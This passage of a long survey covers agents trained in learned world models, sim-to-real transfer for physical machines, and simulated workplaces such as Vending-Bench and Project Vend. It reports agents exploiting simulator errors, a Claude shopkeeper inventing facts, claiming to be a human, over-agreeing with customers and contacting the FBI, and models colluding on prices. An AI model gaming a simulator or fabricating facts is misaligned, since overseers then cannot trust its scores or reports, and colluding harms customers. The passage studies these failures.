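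Critics can reply that a generator determines in advance what an agent can learn from it. POET's five settings all have maximum values, and it could never invent a door, however long it ran. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, acknowledges that the original demonstration still struggled to balance creativity with optimization. SPADE escapes the formal limit because a Python program can express any process a computer can carry out. But Liu and colleagues accept that the designer cannot write an environment more complex than its underlying model can express. SPADE's dependence on human documents also suggests that much of the novelty came from outside the loop. Generators that learn from video, such as DeepMind's Genie, have a wider range but also start from recordings of the world.

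The comparison with evolution is also limited because generated environments can be inaccurate. Animals evolved in the real world, so the regularities they adapted to were real. A language model that designs a thousand simulated companies may build the same false belief about customers into all of them. Measuring regret would not reveal the mistake, because regret measures whether a task is learnable, and a task can be learnable even if what it teaches is false.

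Training in varied environments could still teach an agent how to learn. AdA learned to experiment with unfamiliar objects. SPADE's player at first reasoned out a full answer in advance, but later in training it gathered evidence before committing to an answer. Such habits would help in a real company even if every simulated company had been inaccurate in its details. Cotra's hope of training an AI lawyer on relatively few real cases depends on such habits, but so far the measured gains have been largest on tests that resemble the training.

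Regret and success rates also require an automatic score. Code executors provide one for programs, and checklists can provide one for much of customer support, but legal strategy is much harder to score automatically.

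## Experiments with agents trained inside learned world models

People or language models wrote the code for nearly every environment in which the agents described so far practised. A world model is learned from recordings instead, so it might be able to simulate systems whose rules nobody can write down. Most versions work in four steps:

1. An encoder compresses each observation, such as a video frame, into a short list of numbers.
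2. A second network learns to predict the next list, and usually the reward, from the observations and actions so far.
3. The policy practises on imagined episodes, in which each prediction becomes the starting point for the next.
4. The trained policy goes back to the original environment for testing.

MuZero also learned a model, but it practised in real games. A policy trained entirely on episodes generated by a learned model may not encounter the original environment until the final test.

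### Imaginary fireballs

In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber gave an early and clear demonstration using a scene from the video game Doom, in which the agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. An episode lasts at most 2,100 steps, or about a minute, and the task counts as solved if the agent survives for more than 750 steps on average. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random moves. From these, one network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict what came next, including whether the agent died. They then trained the policy entirely inside these predictions, which they call a dream.

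Some early agents learned to exploit errors in the world model by moving in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. The model was inaccurate in situations that random play had rarely reached. The policy also had access to the model's internal memory, which made these errors easier to exploit.

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the dream more random. Their model predicts a range of possible next frames, and a setting called the temperature controls how widely it samples from that range. They trained agents at five temperatures and measured how many steps each survived:

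| Temperature | In the dream | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Agents trained at the two lowest temperatures learned nothing useful, since they survived no longer in the real game than an agent making random moves, which lasts 210 steps. At a temperature of 0.10, the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. At 1.15, the fireballs moved unpredictably and ways to exploit the model were harder to find, so the agent had to learn to dodge.

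Anyone choosing a temperature by the dream scores would have picked one of the two worst for the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best temperature by testing in the real game, which is easy with Doom but would be expensive with a company. The results also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 556 steps at the best temperature.

Random play is enough to learn about fireballs, but it would never reach the later stages of a harder game. For such games, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed a loop like MBPO's, in which the improved policy keeps gathering new recordings for the model.

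### Diamonds in Minecraft

The Dreamer series of agents uses this kind of loop. One of its hardest tests was finding a diamond in Minecraft, where every episode takes place in a newly generated world and a player must first gather wood, make tools and mine iron. Experienced players take about 20 minutes. DreamerV3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first algorithm to find diamonds without human recordings or a special curriculum. Every agent in the experiment found them within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at the game's normal speed.

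DreamerV3 gathered its own experience in the game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, tested whether an agent could succeed without gathering its own experience. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of play recorded by contractors and did not enter the game until the final test. It first learned to predict the videos, then learned to imitate the players and predict rewards on 20 tasks, and finally improved its policy on imagined episodes.

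Two precautions made model exploitation less likely. Training penalized the policy for straying far from what it had learned by imitation. The policy imitated clips chosen for their successes, but the world model learned to predict from an ordinary sample of play so that it would not predict success too often.

Hafner and colleagues then ran 1,000 hour-long episodes in the real game. Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. No agent had previously found a diamond after learning only from recordings. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3 and trained to imitate the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. OpenAI's earlier VPT agent had imitated 270,000 hours of YouTube videos and seldom got beyond making sticks. Imagined practice improved most on imitation for the hardest items.

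A diamond takes about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, but people planned the sequence of stages, and a fixed list of prompts specified which item the agent should pursue next during the test. The agent's discount factor was 0.997, so it effectively looked about 333 steps ahead, or 17 seconds, and its memory covered 9.6 seconds. The result shows that an agent can learn each stage from recordings and imagined practice, but not that it can work out the stages of a long task for itself.

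Hafner and colleagues also tested the world model separately by asking a person to play inside it. The player could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. In the best earlier Minecraft model, the player could complete only 5, partly because the model filled in large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4's model still made mistakes, such as sometimes changing the items in the player's inventory.

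### Worlds made to order

Dreamer 4's Minecraft model simulates one game, while DeepMind's Genie models generate a new world from a text description. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) reported that Genie 3's worlds ran at 24 frames a second and stayed largely consistent for a few minutes, with a visual memory of about one minute. Genie 3 had trouble simulating interactions between several independent characters, and agents could do little in its worlds besides move around.

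DeepMind has used worlds generated by Genie 3 to train SIMA 2, an agent for three-dimensional environments. In an experiment described in *SIMA 2* (2025), the agent attempted tasks in urban worlds, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. A model based on Gemini scored the attempts, and SIMA 2 then trained on its own experience. Afterwards it did better on most tasks in natural landscapes, which it had not trained in. The tasks were mainly about navigation, and Genie 3 generated both sets of worlds, so an agent that had adapted to errors in Genie 3's physics could have done well in both.

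*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a successor to Genie 3 in October 2026, with sound, better physics and more natural human movement. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* reports that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. That limit is presumably Genie 3's one-minute memory, since DeepMind had already claimed a few minutes of general consistency. Details still drift, and objects can suddenly change or vanish, according to TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible*. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* describes an experiment in which the Gemini 4 Argon model broke robot tasks into steps for Genie 4 to simulate, but the article gives no success rates.

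A model's memory can also be worse in use than it appears in tests. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) had agents explore new worlds for 512 steps and asked four models to predict what a room looked like when the agent returned to it. All four could use real frames from earlier in the session. But when the history contained frames the model had predicted itself, two lost almost all ability to recall earlier scenes. In a long imagined episode, the history soon consists almost entirely of predicted frames.

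### Language models as simulators

Most long projects don't need frame-by-frame simulation. A language model can describe the result of an action in a sentence, whether the action is a click that takes a second or an order that takes a month.

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) applies this idea to agents that use websites and other digital environments, where practice is costly and rewards are often unreliable. Its system, DreamGym, uses a language model that reasons step by step to predict the result of each action and the feedback the agent should get. DreamGym draws on a store of real recordings, adds new interactions to it during training, and generates tasks that challenge the current agent.

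DreamGym's agents beat every other method tested by more than 30% on WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites that is poorly suited to ordinary reinforcement learning. In environments where reinforcement learning is practical but costly, agents trained only on simulated interactions matched two standard methods.

This probably works because language models are trained on a great deal of text about websites, and websites follow conventions. A model can predict that a form will show an error if a required field is empty, even in an online shop that wasn't in its training data. It has much less relevant information for predicting how a particular firm's managers will react to a missed sales target. If the simulator also scores the result, the same error can affect both the result and the score.

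### Reading the rules

An agent may need very little practice if it can read the environment's rules. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, gave a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra the source code of games and control tasks. The agent studied the rules, wrote a program to choose actions, and revised it after test runs. Its programs beat a standard reinforcement learning method that uses no world model on 15 of 16 tasks. In DoorKey, a small maze with a locked door, the coding agent needed 1,789 steps of experience to reach 80% success, compared with 400,000 for DreamerV3. On six instruction-following tasks, the programs it wrote without any practice or examples succeeded every time.

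The approach also worked well with sparse rewards. When only the final result was rewarded, the conventional method won none of its battles on four StarCraft maps. The programs won every battle on three of the maps and 56% on the fourth, where they had won 85% with more frequent rewards.

Access to the source code explains only part of this success. Zhang and colleagues repeated the 16 tasks with an agent that couldn't see the code and could only read the task descriptions and experiment. Having the code improved the score on eight tasks, lowered it on three and made no difference on five. Most of the advantage over reinforcement learning must therefore have come from the coding agent's existing abilities, perhaps including knowledge of these well-known public benchmarks.

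The code mattered much more when the agent could not experiment. On one set of recordings from a simulated kitchen, which included few examples of complete success, programs written with the code finished all four jobs in 92% of trials, compared with 3% for programs written without it.

The programs were worse at precise movement. On nine tasks with simulated walking, running and hopping robots, they averaged 59.9 points, against 80.6 for the best conventional method.

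A language model could try to write a program that simulates something with no available source code, such as a company or an election. Zhang and colleagues cite WorldCoder, an earlier system in which a language model turns its experience of an environment into a program and then uses the program to plan. Such a program would be easier for people to check for mistakes than a neural network, but it could still be wrong about anything the model had not experienced.

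### Predicting orbits without gravity

A world model can make excellent predictions without capturing the cause of what it predicts. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) showed this with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems and trained a network to predict where each planet would go next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in solar systems it had not seen.

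They then tested whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law of gravity,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that had learned this law should need only a few examples to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues showed it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, but its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

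The comparison may be a little unfair. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the positions may contain too little information to work out the size of the force. This objection is weaker for our solar system, where the sample of true forces could have revealed how strongly the sun pulls on each planet.

A test with the board game Othello avoids this problem, because the moves completely determine the board. Networks trained on 20 million games usually predicted legal moves. But when Vafa and colleagues then trained these networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions were often wrong, though they allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The networks had learned enough about the board to predict legal moves, but not enough for tasks that depended on other details.

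The same weakness could mislead an agent that plans with a world model. A model of a shop may correctly predict that sales will rise every December without representing why people buy presents. It could then be badly wrong about what would happen if the shop held its Christmas sale in October.

### Actions nobody recorded

Recordings contain only the actions that someone took. If a shop has never charged more than $10 for a product, its records don't show what would happen at $20. Records can mislead even about common actions, because people usually have reasons for what they do. If the shop cuts prices only when sales are falling, price cuts will tend to come before poor sales, and a model could wrongly learn that discounts drive customers away. Ha and Schmidhuber avoided this second problem by recording random moves, but few companies would set their prices at random.

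Hafner and colleagues measured how well a world model given actions in one setting could predict their effects in others. They trained the model on video from every region of Minecraft, but gave it the players' mouse and keyboard actions only for the Overworld, the ordinary landscape. They tested it in the Nether and the End, two regions with very different scenery and materials. A score of 0% meant the model did no better than one trained without actions, and 100% meant it matched one trained with all of them. It scored 76% on one measure of image accuracy and 80% on another.

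This is good evidence that a model can learn what the controls do in one place and apply that knowledge elsewhere. But the predictions covered only 16 frames, or less than a second, and the model had already seen videos of both regions. An earlier model trained without videos of the Nether made poor predictions there. The test also used controls the model had already learned, and predicting their effects in another place is easier than predicting the effect of an action that has no counterpart in the data.

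Larger versions of DreamerV3 performed better and needed less data. But Vafa and colleagues' network failed to find the law of gravity after training on 20 billion tokens, or small units of data. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates that failure and emphasizes inductive biases, which lead a network to prefer some explanations over others. Vafa and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which a network did recover the law of gravity from orbits, after its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion. Vafa and colleagues' network had only 109 million parameters, so a much larger one might do better.

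Training a larger network on the same records still won't show which of several equally good explanations is true. Scaling up helps more when it adds different data. The data from thousands of shops will probably include some that charged $20. Until a shop tries a policy, the model's predictions about it depend on the model's assumptions.

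## Transfer tests from simulators to physical machines

Simulated results are much easier to check for robots than for prices a shop has never tried, because engineers can run the same policy in a simulator and on a machine, then compare the results. These tests measure the sim-to-real gap directly and show which remedies shrink it.

### Where the gap comes from

Touch is especially hard to simulate because a small error in friction can determine whether a robot grips an object or drops it. When OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a Rubik's Cube, its engineers modelled the cube as 26 rigid pieces that could move in 66 ways. A real cube also bends slightly, and the friction between its pieces varies by brand. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) says the model was meant only as a plausible starting point, not an exact match.

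Motors respond late and gears have some slack, and OpenAI had to add both effects because the physics software left them out. Sensors are also noisy. When a racing drone flies fast, its camera images blur and its estimate of its own position drifts. Machines also wear out, and engineers replace parts. One of OpenAI's older policies averaged 18.8 correct block rotations in a row, but only 4.0 when the team ran it again on modified equipment. Each average comes from only ten trials, but the drop is large. Simulators also leave out some events because nobody thinks of them.

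### Measuring, randomizing and adapting

The most direct remedy is to measure the real machine and adjust the simulator to match, which engineers call system identification. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, did this for SIMPLER, a set of simulated test scenes for two common robots. They replayed recorded commands in the simulator and measured how far the simulated gripper strayed from the real gripper's path. They then searched for the joint stiffness and damping that minimized this error. After the adjustment, the simulated gripper could pick up a can that it had previously missed and the real one had picked up.

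Domain randomization varies the simulator's settings during training to deal with properties that are too hard to measure or that change too often. If a policy works across a wide range of friction values, engineers don't need to know the exact one. OpenAI used this method to train the network that estimated the cube's position from camera images. Without randomization, the network's average error in the cube's orientation was 4° in simulation and 129° in reality. With it, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

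Someone still has to choose the ranges. OpenAI automated that choice:

1. Training starts in a single simulator, set to values measured on the real hand.
2. The program picks one setting, such as friction, fixes it at the edge of its current range, and tests the policy there.
3. If the policy does well, the program widens the range. If it does badly, the program narrows it.

By the end of training on the Rubik's Cube, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s² (the real value is 9.8), and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 cm.

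The team compared automatic and hand-chosen ranges on the simpler task of rotating a block, stopping each trial after 50 successes in a row:

| Training | Average in simulation | Average on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two policies scored nearly the same in simulation, and the one that failed on the real hand scored slightly higher. The simulated test used the manually chosen ranges, so it could not show that those ranges no longer suited the hardware.

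Randomization also encouraged the policy, a network with memory, to adapt during use. In simulation, the hand's first flip of the cube took about 5.6 seconds, and later flips took about 4. When the researchers disabled a joint partway through, failures jumped and then gradually declined, though the policy never fully recovered. The researchers could also tell from the network's memory, with more than 80% accuracy, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. On the real hand, the policy could still turn several faces while the hand wore a rubber glove or had some fingers tied together, but the team did not count its successes.

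The full Rubik's Cube was much harder. Ordinary software worked out the sequence of moves, and the hand had to carry out 26 face turns and 17 flips without dropping the cube. After about 13,000 years of simulated experience, the best policy completed the sequence in two of ten trials and got at least halfway in six. Those trials used a cube with sensors that measured the angle of each face. When the policy relied on cameras alone, it never finished. If all 43 steps were equally reliable, each would have to succeed about 96% of the time to give a 20% success rate.

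### Fifty seconds of real flight

Another remedy is to learn a correction to the simulator from real-world data. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes this method for Swift, a drone that races through seven gates using only its onboard sensors and computer. The team first trained a policy in simulation for 50 minutes on one workstation. They then flew the drone with it around the real track for about 50 seconds while external cameras recorded the drone's exact position. From this data they built two small models, one of the difference between real and simulated acceleration and one of the errors in the drone's estimates of its own position and movement. They added both models to the simulator and trained the policy a little more.

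Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, winning most of its races against each, and set the fastest time by half a second. It lost four races after colliding with the opponent, four after colliding with a gate, and two because it flew too slowly.

Kaufmann and colleagues did not randomize the drone's physics. In separate simulation tests, they compared Swift's method with domain randomization and two other methods. All four worked under ideal conditions. With more realistic sensor noise or aerodynamics, only Swift's method could complete a lap. Because Swift's method had the advantage of real flight data, they also gave the other methods its model of sensor noise. Those methods improved but still could not finish reliably.

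This precise correction fitted only one drone on one track, and Swift could fail if the lighting changed. Swift was not trained to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots often keep flying if the drone still works. The pilots had a week to practise on the same track, so learning it in detail was part of the contest for both sides. A household robot's policy would need a correction that worked in thousands of different kitchens.

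### Balloons, plasma, jets and cars

Alphabet's company Loon used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access. The balloons could only rise, sink or stay level, so they had to find a wind blowing in a useful direction. In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020) trained a controller to keep balloons within 50 km of a chosen point. Because wind forecasts contain errors and measurements are sparse, they trained it on artificially varied wind data. In a 39-day controlled test over the Pacific, it outperformed Loon's previous controller. Loon's *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the company then used the learned system across its fleet.

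Nobody can predict the winds weeks ahead, but the controller could keep observing the balloon's drift and changing altitude in response. It also received a reward for every step within range, so feedback was frequent even though the flight lasted for weeks.

Plasma changes far faster than a balloon's position. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold the hot plasma needed for nuclear fusion. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a network in simulation to command all the control coils of TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland. On the real machine, the network produced several plasma shapes and held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. Engineers have reliable electromagnetic equations for much of this problem, and the controller receives new measurements throughout the run. Although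 the network shaped the plasma successfully, the simulator may not predict every instability that could end a run.

The move from simulation to real flight took longer for fighter jets. In 2020, eight teams entered AlphaDogfight, a simulated air combat contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The top program beat a human pilot 5–0, according to TweakReviews' *AI moves into fighters and wins*. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes how developers uploaded their programs to the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls this the first such test in the air.

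The 5–0 score is not a result about real jets. GZERO Media's *The military jet that acts alone* (2024) notes that the military did not say who won in the air, and that people were aboard the X-62A, ready to take over. The transfer also took a lot of engineering. Edwards Air Force Base says the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, and Breaking Defense reports that the team sometimes revised the flight control software within a day. Although the physics of flight is well understood, the team still needed real flights to make the programs safe enough to use.

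A self-driving car is easier to simulate than its surroundings. The physics of a car is well understood, and a controller can correct its steering many times a second. But a driving simulator also has to model pedestrians and other drivers, who react to the car, and interactions among the self-driving cars themselves, such as the honking in Waymo's parking lot. Li and colleagues note that developers commonly test driving policies in simulation before they use them on the road. The cars were still slow to develop, partly for the safety reasons that Narayanan and Kapoor give. Waymo now carries passengers without a human driver, after years of both simulation and road driving. Its safety record is therefore evidence for using both, and can't show how much simulation would have achieved alone.

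### Whether simulated scores pick the right policy

A simulator can be useful without reproducing reality exactly, provided that the policy with the best simulated score is also the best on the machine. Researchers usually test this by running several policies in both places and calculating the Pearson correlation,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

where xᵢ and yᵢ are policy i's simulated and real scores, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. A value of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, so a better simulated score always goes with a better real one. A value near 0 means that simulated scores say little about real ones.

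Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, scanned a laboratory room to make a virtual copy and had nine policies steer a wheeled robot around obstacles in both. With simulator settings much like those of a 2019 research competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in the simulator, but their real success rates varied widely. They had learned to take shortcuts by hitting walls and sliding along them, which worked in the simulator but not in the laboratory, where the robot stopped when it hit a wall.

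Turning off the sliding and choosing the best level of simulated movement noise raised the correlation to 0.84. The tuned simulator could compare the policies in under a minute, while the real tests took 40.5 hours. Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of settings on the same nine policies and reported the best one, so 0.84 is probably somewhat too high. But the sliding was a physical error in the simulator, so correcting it should help with other policies too. The best noise level was zero, which suggests that their model of the robot's noise was also wrong.

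Li and colleagues had a different aim, because the policies they tested in SIMPLER had learned from real robots. They pointed out that correlation treats all policies alike, however close their real scores are, and therefore proposed a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation. To calculate it, they took the simulator's worst error in ranking each policy against another, measured by the gap between the two policies' real success rates, and averaged these gaps over all policies.

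Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 75% and 20% of the time on the physical machine. A simulator that swaps the top two has an error of 5 points for each of them and 0 for the third, an average of 3.3 points. A simulator that swaps the bottom two has an error of 55 points for each of them and 0 for the first, an average of 36.7 points. Both simulators put one pair in the wrong order, but only the second would seriously mislead an engineer.

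Across three kinds of task with one of the robots, SIMPLER reached an average correlation of 0.92 and a rank violation of 5.6 points. A common shortcut, checking how closely a policy's actions match recorded human ones, reached a correlation of only 0.31. In simulation, the policy Octo-Base failed completely when the robot arm had the wrong colours, while another policy was less affected. Li and colleagues then covered the real arm in gift wrap, and Octo-Base's performance fell more than the other policy's, as the simulation had predicted.

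But three of their six policies were versions of one policy at different stages of training, including one that had barely been trained. Such large differences in skill make policies easier to rank. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five recent policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. SIMPLER's average correlation with reality was 0.40. A newer simulator called REALM reached 0.79, and 0.88 after the policies had been trained briefly in it. Each ranking relied on about 45 real trials per policy, which leaves a standard error of around 7 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%, so some of the simulators' apparent errors may be noise in the real tests. The tasks and robot also differed from the original ones, so the change of policies may not fully explain SIMPLER's fall from 0.92 to 0.40.

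Matching the simulation to the real conditions made an even larger difference in *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023). Scores on a general set of simulated tests had a correlation of −0.48 with results on real robots, so systems that scored higher in simulation tended to do worse on the robots. The correlation was 0.90 for simulations built to mirror the real experiments.

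Simulators learned from data can now also predict how well policies perform on physical machines. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.99 between scores in its learned simulator and a real-world ranking of eight policies, using about 100 hours of computing on one high-end chip. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found strong correlations on four tasks, although its simulator slightly overestimated how well policies performed. This bias barely changes a ranking if it affects every policy about equally.

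Other checks cover few tasks. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, but over only three tasks. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared its simulation with reality on a single task because its scenes are difficult to recreate accurately in the real world.

A high correlation also applies only to the kind of policy tested. Policies trained on real robots have had no opportunity to exploit errors in the simulator later used to evaluate them. New policies trained in that simulator could learn to exploit its errors, as the sliding robot did, so a simulator that works well for evaluation can still be poor for training.

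### What the successes have in common

Most of the successful cases, including Swift, involve well-understood physics, frequent chances to observe and correct, and affordable real trials that reveal the simulator's mistakes.

Accurate physics seems to be the easiest requirement to do without. OpenAI never carefully calibrated its simulated Rubik's Cube, and Loon could not reliably forecast the wind. Both projects trained their policies under varied conditions and let them respond to what they observed. The high failure rate of OpenAI's robot hand suggests that this approach is less reliable when one mistake can end the attempt. Loon's balloons could usually return after drifting out of range.

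Real trials can also be expensive, as they were for the X-62A, but then each correction costs more and fewer are possible. Frequent correction appears to be the hardest advantage to replace, since all of these machines could observe the effects of their actions and respond during the task.

Having all three advantages does not guarantee transfer. The wheeled robot worked in a mapped room, stopped to observe after every short movement, and needed only about six minutes for a real trial, but one wrong collision rule still made the simulator's scores unreliable. Because real trials were short, the mistake was easy to find once somebody looked.

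Like Dreamer 4 in Minecraft, these machines had help with long-term planning. Software supplied the hand's sequence of turns, and Swift received rewards for moving towards the next gate on a track that people had mapped. None of these physical tests measured whether an agent could choose the steps of a long project for itself.

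## Transfer tests from simulated workplaces to real ones

Much office work happens inside software, which engineers can copy exactly. An office simulator can therefore avoid the errors in simulating friction and motor delay that cause problems for robots. But engineers cannot copy the people a worker deals with through the software, or the judgement of whoever decides whether a job was done well.

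### The parts of a simulated workplace

Developers usually build training environments for language-model agents from four parts: a copy of a software system, a task, simulated users and a verifier. AppWorld, a common example, has nine everyday applications, about 100 simulated users and 735 tasks. The agent operates the applications by writing short programs, and it sees the result of each before writing the next. When it finishes, hidden tests check whether the applications are in the right state.

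Each part makes assumptions about real work:

| Part | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Copy of the software | Everything relevant is in the system, and a restart undoes any mistake |
| Task | Somebody has already decided what needs doing and can state it clearly |
| Simulated users | Real people would make the same requests, complaints and false claims |
| Verifier | An employer would accept any work that passes the check |

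A simulated company can satisfy the first assumption and still violate the other three. In the best-documented test, which was small, language models ran a simulated vending machine and then a real shop.

### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, built *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) around a job whose steps are all easy but which goes on for months. An agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine with twelve slots. It looks for wholesalers with a search engine, orders stock by email, sets prices, and sends instructions to a second program that stands in for the person who fills the machine. Each action moves the simulated clock forward five minutes to five hours. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

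The language model GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, using information about real wholesalers. A formula determines how much customers buy. For each product, GPT-4o chooses a reference price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales for each 1% change in price. If the elasticity is −2, a price 10% above the reference cuts sales by about 20%. The program then adjusts sales for the day, the month, the weather and the variety of products, and adds random noise.

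The score is the agent's final cash plus the value of its unsold stock. Over five runs each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, o3-mini $907 and GPT-4o $335, less than it started with. One person who tried the task for five hours finished with $844. The person's run covered only 67 simulated days, while o3-mini's longest lasted 222, so the totals are not directly comparable.

Runs also varied widely around these averages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made money in only three of its five runs and sold nothing in at least one. In its shortest run, it assumed that an order had arrived when it hadn't, could not fill the machine, and declared the business closed. When it kept being charged the $2 fee, it tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when a model's memory filled up, so a larger memory alone might not prevent them.

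### The same job in a real office

In early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* presents this as the next step after Vending-Bench. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers through the company's messaging system, while Andon Labs staff did the physical work. The shop lost money. Some of its failures had already appeared in the simulation, but others could not have done:

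| Failure in the real shop | Original Vending-Bench |
|---|---|
| Acted on invented facts, including a payment account that did not exist | Similar failures appeared |
| Sent alarmed emails to security staff after claiming to be a person in a blue blazer | A similar breakdown appeared |
| Gave discounts and free goods to customers who pressed for them | Impossible, because customers could not speak |
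| Passed up $100 for a pack of drinks that cost $15 online | Impossible, because customers never made offers |
| Charged $3 for a drink that was free from a nearby fridge | Impossible, because the demand formula left out competitors |

The simulation therefore predicted breakdowns in the agent's own reasoning but not failures that depended on customers, which were expensive. The shop's worst loss came after employees started asking for tungsten cubes, which Claude bought and then priced below cost. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to agree to requests. The simulation could not reveal that weakness because its customers never asked for anything.

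The comparison is imperfect because the shop used a newer model with different tools, and its customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make Claude misbehave. Parts of the real shop were also staged, because Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler and the email tool could not send real emails.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a more successful second phase, in which the agent ran on newer models and had a customer database, a web browser and stock records showing what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. But the changes overlapped, and employees had also grown tired of asking for discounts, so the effect of each is hard to measure.

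Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, to impose discipline. This agent cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses. Neither agent objected when an engineer proposed a contract to fix the price of onions in advance, which a 1958 American law forbids. When another employee reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper offered them a security job at less than the minimum wage.

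Andon Labs used what it had learned from the shop to improve the simulator. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version simulates a full year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The Swift team also used real flights to correct its drone simulator, but it could fit the correction automatically from 50 seconds of flight, whereas someone had to notice each problem in the shop and write it into the simulation.

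Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the new version. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when three models ran competing machines. The competition makes the two figures hard to compare, and the human figure was not measured in a test. The models also began to coordinate prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum it had suggested.

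A model can score higher without being better at general management. Petersson (2026), in a talk also called *Vending-Bench*, says Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7. He links this to Anthropic's statement that it had dropped a part of training meant to develop business skills. If he is right, the earlier scores partly reflected practice at similar tasks, the difficulty Cotra raised about testing for transfer.

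### Shops with employees and rent

By 2026 Andon Labs considered vending machines too easy. It leased a shop in San Francisco for three years at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, $100,000 and a credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna manages two human employees. Five months after the project became public, $60,000 was left, according to a reporter's visit described in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). An agent-run café in Stockholm was still unprofitable in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

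These results are poor, but nobody ran a matching shop with a human manager, and a capable person might also have struggled to sell candles and board games at that address. Five months' rent in San Francisco comes to $37,500, which would explain nearly all of the fall if it came out of Luna's budget.

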